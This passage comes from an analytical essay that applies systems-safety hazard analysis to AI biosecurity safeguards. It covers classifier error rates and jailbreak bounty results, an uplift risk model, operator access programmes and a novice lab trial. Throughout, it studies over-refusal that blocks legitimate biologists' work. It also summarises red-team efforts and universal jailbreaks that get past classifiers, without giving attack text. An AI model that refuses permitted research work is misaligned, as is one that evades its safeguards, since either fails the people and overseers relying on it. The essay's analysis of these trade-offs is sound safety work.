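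A safeguard can also work correctly while the system around it fails. In one of Sharma and colleagues' tests, the output classifier flagged harmful content, but an error in the surrounding software still let testers receive up to 128 further tokens. Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in its August 2026 risk report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company's biological classifiers did not run on its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Contractors are easier to identify than the general public, so the danger was probably smaller than the figure of 133 million suggests. But a classifier's error rate on ordinary traffic doesn't account for traffic that never reaches it.

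### Safeguards add hazards of their own

Most airliners carry a Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about nearby aircraft and tells them how to avoid a collision. It is a safeguard against aircraft getting too close together. Leveson lists six hazards that its designers considered:

- TCAS causes or contributes to a near collision in the air.
- It causes or contributes to a manoeuvre into the ground.
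- It causes or contributes to the pilot losing control of the aircraft.
- It interferes with other safety systems on board.
- It interferes with the ground-based air traffic control system, for example with its radar or radio.
- It interferes with a safety-related instruction from air traffic control, such as one to avoid bad weather.

A safety device can create a hazard without malfunctioning. The collision-avoidance system TCAS and air traffic controllers both keep aircraft apart, but a TCAS warning could lead a pilot away from where a controller needs the aircraft to be. Leveson therefore wants engineers who add a safety device to examine its effect on the aircraft, air traffic control and the wider transport system.

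An AI developer's safeguards have the same relationship to medical research. Both exist to protect people from disease, and a safeguard can obstruct the research:

> The served model refuses help that a cleared biologist needs. [L-2]

This hazard can also lead to L-1. If the biologist is working on a treatment during an outbreak, the refusal may delay it, and people may die as a result.

Anthropic accepted much of this hazard when it launched Fable 5. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked almost all biology requests at first, because its tests indicated that the model could give an attacker significant help not available elsewhere, and a precise classifier would have taken weeks or months longer to build. In August 2026 it released a classifier with a rewritten constitution, which reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker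 model, Opus 5, by about 85%. Patients trying to understand a laboratory result should now rarely notice the classifier. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic states that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

Anthropic attributes the remaining blocks to the overlap between weapons work and medicine. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also keeps a safety margin by blocking some requests that are very likely harmless. It checked that the new classifier still generally responds to harmful and dual-use content, but did not report how often the classifier misses such content, so the 85% measures progress only on L-2.

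Some evidence comes from outside the company. *BioFirewall* (2026), a proposal for screening genetic designs produced by AI agents, tested how two Claude models respond to toxin sequences and harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 82.8% of the toxin sequences and 37.6% of the harmless ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Counting refusals as detections raises the detection rate about tenfold, so how good a screener Sonnet 5 appears to be depends on how refusals are counted. *BioFirewall* cautions that a refusal doesn't establish that the model examined the sequence at all. A biologist whose harmless sequence is refused gets no help, whether or not the model examined it.

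The obvious way to reduce L-2 is to exempt people who have a good reason to ask. Anthropic lets some organisations use models without the real-time classifiers after manually checking their legitimacy and information security. It also offers life scientists a verification programme with more permissive safeguards. But exemptions create accounts worth stealing. Anthropic lists misuse of these exemptions among the ways an attacker could get lasting help from its models. It considers this unlikely, and pays outside firms to look for leaked access keys, especially those of exempt organisations.

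Setting a classifier to block at a lower level of suspicion makes missed attacks less likely and needless refusals more likely. A more accurate classifier can reduce both and so weaken the conflict between L-1 and L-2, which is the goal of much of the published research.

### How well do the classifiers work?

Sharma and colleagues first built a prototype that prioritized resistance to attack over everything else. They invited 405 people to try to get past it, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The testers spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons. Nobody submitted a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, so few people would have wanted to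 use it.

An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, reduced the success rate of a large set of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to the wider set of CBRN weapons, which includes biological ones, it wrongly blocked about 1.74% of ordinary traffic, more than the 0.38% people often quote for this kind of protection.

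A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported three changes to the design. They replaced the separate checks on input and output with one classifier that evaluates the answer together with the question. They then added a first check that takes less computation, so that the classifier runs only on suspicious exchanges. Finally, they used a probe for this first check, which is a simple calculation on the numbers the model already produces while writing its answer and so adds almost no computation. In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the stronger classifier, and the two scores together determine whether the exchange is blocked.

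Their comparison of the successive systems looks like this:

| System | Computing cost, relative to the older system | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of users' traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system with separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, strong classifier second | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
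| Final system, with a probe first | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

A serious weakness here means a method that got more than five of eight CBRN questions answered, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The refusal figure for the final system comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, during which the classifiers ran without blocking anyone.

The clearest result is that the safeguard's cost has fallen. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the final system costs roughly 1% as much as running a large model, so cost is no longer a good reason to leave such a safeguard out.

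The evidence on resistance is encouraging but thin. Testers found only one serious weakness in the final system in about 198,000 attempts and 1,700 hours. At the older system's rate, they would have found about four. If the attempts had been independent, which they were not, testers would still have had roughly a one in nine chance of finding one or none at that rate. An earlier stage of the same research also calls for caution. Nobody in the reward programme for the two-stage system without a probe found a universal jailbreak, but experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

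Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% refusal rate an 87% drop from the 2025 rate of 0.38%. In the side-by-side comparison, the drop is only about a third, because the older system refused 0.073% of traffic under the newer settings. The final system also refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The summary describes 0.05% as the rate for harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues measured it over all queries, but this probably makes little difference because nearly all of them are harmless.

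For L-2, an average over all traffic can be badly misleading. Suppose one request in a thousand comes from a professional biologist. A system that refused half of those requests and no others would have a refusal rate of 0.05%. Fable 5 at launch shows that this worry is realistic. A useful figure would be the refusal rate among cleared biologists doing their ordinary work, which neither classifier paper reports. Sharma and colleagues did find that extra refusals were more noticeable for chemistry questions when the classifier covered chemical weapons.

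### From error rates to risk

A developer that knows how often its safeguards fail still doesn't know how many deaths they prevent. Clymer and colleagues try to connect the two with a quantitative model of uplift. The model covers novices, whom they define as people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

The developer has experts write a set of harmful requests that a novice would need answered. Testers then try to get the answers from the protected model, and the developer records how long each answer takes. Because bans would interrupt the work too often, the developer tells testers when they would have lost an account, instead of banning them, and adds a penalty to their time. The penalty is based on a separate test of how hard it is to get a new account. The developer uses these times to estimate how much time the safeguards add for an attacker.

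That estimate goes into these equations:

U(post) = R(post) − R(none)

R(x) = a × D × ∫ pₓ(t) f(t) dt

U(post) is the uplift from the protected model. R(post) is the yearly risk with that model available, and R(none) is the risk without any AI assistant. The letter a is the number of attempts a year, and D is the expected damage from each success. The function pₓ(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after t months of work in situation x, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to work. The integral averages the chance of success over all attackers.

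The model handles safeguards as a delay. If an attacker needs r answers and can use Q of them per month, the work takes r/Q months with the unprotected model. Safeguards add E(r) months, the time it takes to get round them for r requests:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here "pre" means the model before the developer adds safeguards. An attacker can reach the same chance of success with the protected model as with the unprotected one, but it takes longer.

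The May 2025 version of the paper almost certainly contains a misprint. Its equation for R(none) uses p_pre, the success curve for the unprotected model, although Clymer and colleagues have just defined p_none as the chance of success without an AI assistant. As printed, the equation would compare the protected model with the unprotected one, so any safeguard that slowed attackers would produce a negative uplift. The calculation below uses p_none.

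In this example with invented numbers, attackers make 10 attempts a year, each lasting six months, and a success causes 1,000 units of harm. Each month of work adds 0.0001 to an attempt's chance of success if the attacker has no AI, and 0.0004 if they have the unprotected model. Safeguards double the time an attacker needs, so six months with the protected model achieve as much as three with the unprotected one.

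| Situation | Chance of success after six months | Risk (10 × 1,000 × chance) | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 6 × 0.0001 = 0.0006 | 6 | 0 |
| Unprotected model | 6 × 0.0004 = 0.0024 | 24 | 18 |
| Protected model | 3 × 0.0004 = 0.0012 | 12 | 6 |

The safeguards halve the risk but remove two thirds of the uplift, because 6 of the 24 units of risk would exist without any AI. To remove all the uplift in this example, the safeguards would have to make the work take four times as long. With an even longer delay, the formula would give a negative uplift, but only because Clymer and colleagues assume that attackers keep using the model in the same way. In reality, an attacker would stop using a model that only slowed them down.

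### What the developer has to assume

Most of this model's inputs describe conditions outside the boundary. The number of attempts depends on how many people intend to cause harm. The damage depends largely on the public response, and the chance of success without AI depends on access to materials and execution. Clymer and colleagues have experts estimate these quantities because a developer can't set them.

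In the example, the two-thirds reduction holds whatever the number of attempts and the damage per success, because both multiply every row of the table equally. A developer could therefore claim it without knowing either quantity. A safety case needs more than this relative reduction, because its main claim is that the risk stays below a fixed level. If that level is an uplift of 10 units a year, the protected model meets it with an uplift of 6. If the number of attempts then rises to 20, the uplift becomes 12 and the claim is false, even though nothing inside the boundary has changed.

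The model could itself raise the number of attempts by making a difficult project look possible, and a test of the safeguards would not reveal this. Clymer and colleagues assume the number is fixed. They acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but say a developer can compensate by choosing cautious values. If the protected model raised attempts from 10 to 15, the risk would be 18 with the model and 6 without AI, so the uplift would be 12 instead of 6.

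The length of the delay is also uncertain, although it is the one input the developer can measure directly. Anthropic's safeguards report describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of 339 people who got past the classifiers on the opening question, only four got answers to all eight, and they needed about 50 hours on average. That is a strong result for the classifiers, but 50 hours is little more than a working week. If every attacker in the invented example lost only that much time, the risk would fall from 24 to about 23, rather than to 12.

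The real delay is probably longer. Nearly all the people who got past the opening question failed to finish, and a typical novice would probably do worse. Repairs and bans would force an attacker to start again. Jailbreaks also tend to make a model's answers worse, which the uplift model leaves out because it counts only time. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, two ways round the older classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. But once someone publishes a working universal jailbreak, other attackers need hardly any time to find one. Anthropic regards this as the most important threat to its safeguards.

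Sharma and colleagues instead model an attacker who has to complete a series of steps and may get a poor answer at any of them. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60% at each step, the chance of getting one at every step of a ten-step process is about 0.6%. Even imperfect safeguards could therefore reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude. This result depends on the steps being independent, and a universal jailbreak is dangerous because it makes them succeed together. They present the calculation as an illustration, and it is weakest for universal jailbreaks, the case that worries Anthropic most.

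Repair time matters for the same reason. Clymer and colleagues simulated a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly made all safeguards useless. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers still had to do the rest of the work. They conclude that a developer who commits to fixing the problem or restricting access within one month would act in time. But a month would be far too long if an attacker could do serious harm within days of getting the answers.

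Anthropic's 2025 report argues that nobody can ground the risk in solid real-world statistics, and that confident quantitative statements about the expected damage are not currently feasible. The company instead identifies the most likely paths to harm and tries to put significant obstacles in them. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Their position is the stronger one as long as developers use the model to find out which assumptions a conclusion depends on. Whether an obstacle is significant depends on how many attackers there are and how much time they will spend, so a qualitative argument relies on the same unknowns but leaves them unstated. Anthropic is right to be cautious about the final figure, which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

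Both approaches focus on an attacker who needs dozens of answers over weeks or months. The hazard statement is broader, because a single answer can count as actionable assistance. Anthropic acknowledges that it offers less protection when an attacker needs only a little guidance, and that it isn't certain how likely such cases are.

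## What is the hazard in a deployed application?

An automatic door can close on someone wherever it is, and Leveson uses it to show how a component's surroundings add hazards. In a building, people must be able to escape from a fire, so it is reasonable to require that the door opens whenever someone tries to open it. On a train, a door that followed this rule could open between stations while working exactly as its designers intended for the building.

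Leveson lists six hazards for the door once it is part of a train:

- The door is open when the train starts.
- It opens while the train is moving.
- It opens while the train is not properly aligned with a platform.
- It closes while someone is in the doorway.
- It closes on an obstruction and doesn't reopen, or it reopens and doesn't close again.
- Nobody can open it for an emergency evacuation between stations.

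Leveson argues that nobody could find the hazards of the whole train by studying the door alone. Preventing one hazard on the list can also cause another. A door that opens only at a platform keeps passengers from falling onto the track, but traps them if the train stops in a burning tunnel. Her design constraints make an exception for emergencies, when people must be able to open the doors anywhere, as long as the train has stopped.

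A served AI model is a component too, and operators put it into products that differ as much as an office and a train. With the boundary around one of those products, the hazard becomes:

> The application lets a user whose identity and purpose are unverified assemble a usable plan for a biological weapon from its answers, stored documents and tools. [L-1]

The hazard in a deployed application concerns a person, who may be one of many behind the operator's account, and a plan that person can put together from several sources. The hazard for the served model concerned assistance given to an account. An application could be in this hazardous state even if no single answer would count as actionable assistance.

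Purpose is harder to verify than identity. An operator can check a person's passport and employer, but it can check their purpose only indirectly, for example by confirming that the employer has approved a research project. The person may still have another purpose in mind.

### What an operator adds to the model

The operator writes instructions that the model receives with each conversation, for example to discuss only parcels and refunds. The operator controls the wording of these instructions but only influences whether the model follows them.

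A database can supply knowledge that the developer deliberately left out of the training data. Even the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could use text that researchers gave them, and an operator that connects a library of virology papers supplies such text for every question its users ask. McDermid and colleagues therefore want the safety argument for the specific product to justify any such connection, separately from the argument for the general model.

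Tools can let the application carry out more of the steps that lead to L-1. Materials are normally outside the application boundary, but a product that can order from laboratory suppliers gives its users a way to obtain them.

Memory across sessions can make the hazard more or less likely. A product that remembers earlier conversations can help a user combine answers from several months into one plan. The same record could also help the operator notice that questions that look ordinary individually are alarming as a series. An operator that deletes conversations every day, perhaps to protect its customers' privacy, loses the chance to notice patterns that develop over months.

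The operator also decides how much it knows about its users and whether its staff review anything. An email address is weak evidence of who someone is, while a university login is much better. Staff can stop an answer if they review it before the user receives it, but a week later they can only limit its effects.

### What the developer and the operator can each see

Requests from all of an operator's users reach the developer under one account. Unless the operator marks which requests come from the same person, the developer can't easily distinguish one persistent user from fifty curious ones. It can suspend the whole account, but that would also cut off any doctors and researchers who use the product.

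Developers partly make up for this by requiring operators to report problems. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* obliges customers to notify the company within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access, which helps only if the customer notices the problem.

How a customer reaches the model can also reduce what the developer sees. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a guide to the company's scheme for security professionals, says that people must by default be able to review automated safety flags. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers Claude models, doesn't yet support such reviews, so Anthropic has limited the scheme there to customers exempt from its data-retention rules.

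The operator knows more than the developer about the user but less about the safeguards. It may know the user's employer, past questions and uploaded documents, but the developer's classifier can block an exchange without explanation. In an email that a customer published as coming from the company, Anthropic (2026) tells approved organisations that are still blocked to check their organisation's ID, confirm that the work is within the scope of their approval, and then send in the details so that Anthropic's staff can review the block. A developer has a good reason to reveal little, since explaining why a classifier fired would also help someone trying to get past it.

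As a result, neither company can interpret a blocked request with confidence. Suppose a hospital's application shows that a user's questions have triggered the classifier four times. The hospital may know that the user is a virologist on night duty, but not whether the questions resembled weapons work or merely contained the name of a virus. The developer may know what the questions resembled, but not who asked them. If the hospital guesses wrongly, it either suspends a virologist during an outbreak or leaves an attacker's account open.

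### Three products on the same model

Suppose three operators build on the same served model. The first runs a public chatbot with web search and memory, open to anyone with an email address. The second runs a research assistant for biologists whose identity and employer the operator has checked. The assistant can search papers and laboratory records, and the model's developer has relaxed the biology classifiers for this application. The third runs a customer-service bot for a parcel company that can look up a delivery and arrange a refund.

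| Hazard | Public chatbot | Research assistant | Customer-service bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful help | It lets an unverified user assemble a usable plan from its answers, web searches and memory. [L-1] | It gives a verified biologist help outside their approved work, such as help with a weapon. [L-1] | It answers specialist questions about biology. [L-1] |
| Wrong person | No separate hazard, because anyone may use it | Someone else is using a verified biologist's account. [L-1] | No separate hazard, because anyone may use it |
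| Onward disclosure | No separate hazard, because its answers should already be fit for anyone | People outside the verified group can read its restricted answers or documents. [L-1] | No separate hazard, for the same reason |
| Needless refusal | It refuses help that a clinician needs for a patient. [L-2] | It refuses help that approved research needs. [L-2] | None |

The chatbot's list is closest to the general statement of the application hazard. Its operator knows almost nothing about the users, so the operator has to choose one level of detail for all of them. The operator can reduce L-2 by separating everyday medical questions from specialist ones, as Anthropic did when it refined its biology classifier. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards* reports that health professionals could also get more help with clinical tasks.

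A detailed answer about a virus may be what the research assistant's customer pays for, but it would be hazardous if the public chatbot gave it to a stranger. Once the operator has verified its users, the main hazards are that someone else might be using an account and that the answers might be kept or shared outside the application. A biologist might paste an answer into a notebook that the whole department can open, or leave the institution and keep a copy. The operator cannot control text that has left the application, just as it could not control downloaded weights.

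Verification also doesn't rule out insider threats. A biologist with a genuine passport and job could still want to cause harm, and that intention is outside the system's boundary. The operator can't inspect motives, but it can compare requests with the approved project and require a second person to approve unusual ones.

The parcel company's hazard is much broader than the chatbot's, and much easier to prevent. No medical research depends on the company's bot, so the operator can exclude specialist biology altogether without causing L-2. It could also choose a model that knows little biology, which would be more robust because the hazard would no longer depend on whether the model follows its instructions.

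"Customer-service bot" is too vague a description to settle the list, however. If the company sells laboratory supplies instead of delivering parcels, questions about biology become part of the service, and refusing them could delay research. An ordering tool would add a further hazard, that the bot accepts an order for a controlled material from a buyer nobody has checked. [L-1]

### How verified access works in 2026

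Developers now relax some safeguards for customers they have checked, and OpenAI has more than one such programme for biology. To use its mainline models for this work, an organisation must provide evidence of its identity, the applicant must show that they are authorised to act for it, and the research purpose must fit the organisation's mission. Approved uses include vaccine development, genomics, biosafety and supervised teaching. The terms cover channels for reporting misconduct, regular reviews of who has access, and a named person who watches for insider threats.

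OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a similar arrangement for selected institutions. The models may give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, which serve both medicine and weapons work, but OpenAI still blocks output associated with weapons and monitors for abuse. This closely matches the research assistant's list, in which one kind of harmful help remains a hazard even for a verified user.

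OpenAI restricts its specialised life-sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, more tightly. Axios reported in *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (April 2026) that the first customers would be selected companies working on human health or other legitimate research. In *Request access*, OpenAI asks institutions to admit only people with a defined, approved need and to withdraw access promptly. Applicants also go through a government ID check.

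Some of these customers are operators themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces support for developers who build defensive applications on GPT-Rosalind. One of them, Fourth Eon Biosecurity, is testing the model in a system that screens DNA orders and writes detailed threat assessments. These assessments help staff decide whether to fill an order, but they could be hazardous if the customer who placed the order saw them, so the application also has to control who they are shared with.

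Anthropic is at an earlier stage in biology, where it is setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to its Mythos-class models and has enrolled the first participants. It separately offers scientists 10,000 free or discounted seats, for which the head of a laboratory has to verify their position, but these seats don't lift the biology restrictions. A developer may therefore know who a biologist is and still treat the account as uncleared.

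There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, because the ability to find and fix a weakness also helps an attacker exploit it. The expanded programme has three tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports tests in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted each of ten simulated, multistage operations five times. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds the success rate without safeguards and treats it as representing the highest tier.

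| Access | Who can get it | What it allows | Result for Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Reviewing code, fixing known flaws, sorting alerts | Safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Safeguards blocked 46 attempts; 4 succeeded |
| Red Team | Organisations, usually up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks | Safeguards blocked none; 34 succeeded |
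| Specialized | Organisations, usually up to 25 users, reviewed with the US government | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | 67.6% succeeded |

The tiers differ in what they permit. Red Team users had a 68% success rate, almost the same as the model's with no safeguards. That tier still blocks some actions, such as deploying ransomware, but for the operations in this test, almost all the protection comes from checking the customer. If someone steals a Red Team account, the classifiers will do little to stop similar work.

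The results for general access are good but limited. If one attempt in twenty could get through, 50 attempts would still all fail about 8% of the time, and that figure assumes the attempts are independent, which five attempts at the same challenge are not. The test described in the reports measured whether the model can carry out operations, not whether determined people could get past the safeguards. The reports also don't show how often Defense Access blocks work it is supposed to allow, though Anthropic warns approved users that this will sometimes happen.

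Some evidence also suggests that restricted access can support a great deal of legitimate work. According to Help Net Security, partners in an earlier programme, Project Glasswing, used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified software weaknesses between April and July 2026. ETV Bharat notes that the totals come from 33 reports and that organisations classified their findings differently. The figure doesn't show how many weaknesses the partners would have found with other tools. Comparable figures for the biology programmes do not seem to be public.

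Anthropic's rules address both of the research assistant's main hazards. To control who has access, Anthropic requires organisations in the two higher tiers to use company-managed devices, background checks and phishing-resistant logins. If an organisation exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it complies. Anthropic also requires customers to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse. Organisations with an exemption can use the programme internally with no data retained, in which case Anthropic would depend heavily on the customer's own records.

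To control onward disclosure, Anthropic looks at who the work is for. In an earlier version of the guide, Anthropic lists the risk that someone might divert the capabilities or pass them on as a reason to refuse an organisation. Approval covers only work on the customer's own systems. A customer that wants to serve others needs a separate approval for each service or product, and the guide distinguishes three kinds:

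- In a managed service, the customer's staff use the model and hand over only finished work that they have reviewed.
- In a constrained product, outside users run something built on the model but can't direct the model or see its raw output.
- An unconstrained product is anything else for outside users, such as a chatbot they can prompt.

The earlier version accepted applications only for managed services. Anthropic later opened applications for constrained products with Defense Access, but still accepts none for unconstrained ones. Access to a restricted model is therefore easier to get when a product limits what its users can do with the model. Anthropic has used the same approach in its own products. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that the restricted model was available inside Claude Security, a finished product, and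 would come to partners' security tools later.

These cybersecurity approvals don't change any biology safeguards. The three categories would still suit biology, but they would exclude the research assistant if an outside company sold it, because biologists need to ask their own questions and read the answers. A university that ran the assistant for its own staff would fit the categories more easily.

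Verification also takes time, so the conflict over the train door arises again. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but currently takes longer. A similar delay for biologists at the start of an outbreak could do real harm. Leveson's solution suggests preparing the exception in advance, by verifying health agencies and vaccine laboratories before they need access. OpenAI has begun to do something like this by giving selected public-health partners access to GPT-Rosalind, including the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine development.

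### Upstream and downstream safety

The three products need two kinds of safety work, which McDermid and colleagues call upstream and downstream. Upstream work examines a general-purpose model largely apart from any particular use. Developers measure its abilities, have experts attack it, and add safeguards. Downstream work is the older practice of assessing a product where people will use it. Their example is a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit its force. In a factory the people at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to disable the robot's autonomy before they start work.

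Developers' categories of catastrophic risk, such as biosecurity, become hazards in the downstream sense only after someone works out what they would mean in a specific product. McDermid and colleagues compare these categories to what engineers call "particular risks", where one failure has far-reaching consequences, as when an aircraft engine bursts and cuts fuel and hydraulic lines.

Upstream results apply fairly directly to the public chatbot, because its users can ask the same open-ended questions as the developer's testers, but the operator still has to test web search and memory. McDermid and colleagues think the link between the two kinds of work matters only when someone adapts a general model for a specific purpose, not when people use it directly. That seems too narrow for a chatbot whose operator has added tools and stored data.

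Upstream results can be misleading for the research assistant. Downstream engineers often use a method called HAZOP, which prompts them to look for deviations such as "omission" (something is missing that should be there) and "commission" (something is there that should not be). A detailed answer about virology is a commission in the public chatbot, but its absence is an omission in the research assistant. A tester who has only the model and the question can't tell whether answering or refusing is the error. A high refusal rate could therefore reassure the developer while the refusals hinder verified biologists in their work.

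The hazard of the parcel company's bot depends mostly on downstream decisions, such as limiting the subjects it discusses and choosing a smaller model. But if the operator keeps a highly capable model, the operator needs the upstream results to know what users could reach if they got past the bot's instructions.

All three products use the same model, so they can also fail together. McDermid and colleagues warn about such common-mode failures, in which several systems fail in the same way at the same time. For example, a universal jailbreak could affect the chatbot and the parcel bot on the same day. A second filter based on the same model may add less protection than the operator expects, because it could have the same blind spots.

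McDermid and colleagues also contrast downstream targets, which may allow one unsafe failure per million operations or hours, with tests in which tens of per cent of jailbreak attempts succeeded. That comparison is now dated, because Cunningham and colleagues later tested classifiers that were much harder to get past. Neither set of tests gives a failure rate for a particular product, because expert attacks don't represent how its users behave.

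A developer could try to avoid separate downstream analyses by checking its model against every possible use. McDermid and colleagues doubt that this works well even for simpler components. One of them advised on an electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the rear wheels only, or to the back axle, and the team found it harder to allow for every arrangement than to analyse one actual car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. Anthropic, as a developer, in effect takes part in downstream work by approving each outside cybersecurity service separately. It aims to finish each review in about a week, which is practical for a limited programme but would be hard to extend to every product built on its models.

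## What is the hazard in society around the AI system?

The narrower boundaries all end where an answer leaves the model or the product. What happens next depends on DNA suppliers, laboratories, police forces and hospitals. With all of them inside the boundary, the hazard becomes:

> A person intending mass harm has usable instructions, materials and a place to work at the same time, and nobody able to intervene knows. [L-1]

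A harmful answer from an AI system was the whole hazard for the safeguarded model, but it is only one contributing condition for the hazard in society. The hazard would be the same whether the instructions came from an open-weight model, a served model whose safeguards failed, a textbook or a colleague. A model could also give a harmful answer without putting society in this state, if the person who receives it can't get the materials.

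At the narrower boundaries, people's intentions were part of the environment, so a developer had to assume that someone with the worst intentions would turn up. When the system includes society, intention is a state of the system, and it may be common or rare. An analyst can ask how many people want to cause mass harm, what discourages them and who notices. Nobody strictly controls another person's intentions, but the hazard exists only when all its conditions hold at once. Society can therefore prevent it by removing any other condition, or by making sure that someone who can act finds out. A supplier with a vague suspicion and nobody to report it to is not someone who can act.

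Leveson's chemical plant gained further hazards once the town was inside the boundary, such as having no medical treatment ready. The same happens here:

> An outbreak is spreading, and health services have not detected it or cannot treat it. [L-1]

> A supplier or regulator holds up materials that legitimate research needs. [L-2]

### What lies between an answer and a loss

Someone with correct instructions still has to carry them out in a laboratory. The largest public trial of how much AI helps people do this ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind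 or OpenAI, without safety classifiers.

The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no method, and could try as often as they liked. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), and five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The AI group succeeded more often on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The AI group's largest advantage was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions,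 the difference in success rate at that task was significant.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the five tasks in an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% interval, 0.74 to 2.62, includes no effect and even a small disadvantage. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped. The AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

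The trial could have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial would have produced a significant result only about 36% of the time if AI had doubled the odds of success, and about 73% if it had tripled them.

For the society hazard, the low completion rate matters as much as the comparison. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, so two of the conditions in the hazard statement were already met, and about 94% of participants still failed. The researchers had also simplified some tasks and did not ask participants to combine them into one project. But a determined attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, and a trained biologist would start with more skill than the study's novices.

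### What the trial can't show about 2026 models

The trial used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and a few newer ones that became available partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst case or the effect of combining models with laboratory automation.

Some of the obstacles they saw may be smaller now. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, but Hong and colleagues note that newer, specialised systems make fewer such errors. Other obstacles seem more likely to last. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Participants who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. People with more practice might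 have got more help from the same models.

Developers claim more about their 2026 models than the trial found. Anthropic's tests indicated that Claude Fable 5 could give an attacker significant help not available elsewhere. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also signed an open letter in June 2026 warning of "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons will meaningfully erode, as The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports.

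These claims are compatible with the trial. A model can help significantly with a question while the person asking still fails in the laboratory. SecureBio found that early versions of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert on its tests, but Hong and colleagues found that strong test scores can overstate how much a model helps novices in a laboratory. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models. Planning as if the benefit were still 1.4 times per task would be unwise, but there is no good basis for another figure.

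### Adapting society to the model

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) distinguish two ways to reduce harm from AI. "Capability-modifying" measures, such as filtering training data, adding classifiers and restricting access, change which AI systems people develop or who can use them. Adaptation changes the society around the AI systems and leaves the systems as they are. Bernardi and colleagues draw a parallel with climate policy, where governments can both cut emissions and build for a warmer climate.

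They give three reasons why changing the AI systems will not be enough. First, training a model to a given level of ability keeps getting cheaper, so more developers will be able to do it, and governments can't sensibly supervise them all. Second, safeguards fail because some developers leave them out, users get round them, and thieves may steal the model's weights. Third, restrictions block good uses, including research on disease, as well as bad ones.

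Narayanan and Kapoor had also wanted most defences outside the model, but Bernardi and colleagues ask for both kinds. They sort adaptation by where it interrupts the path to harm:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use of AI less likely, for example through a credible threat of punishment.
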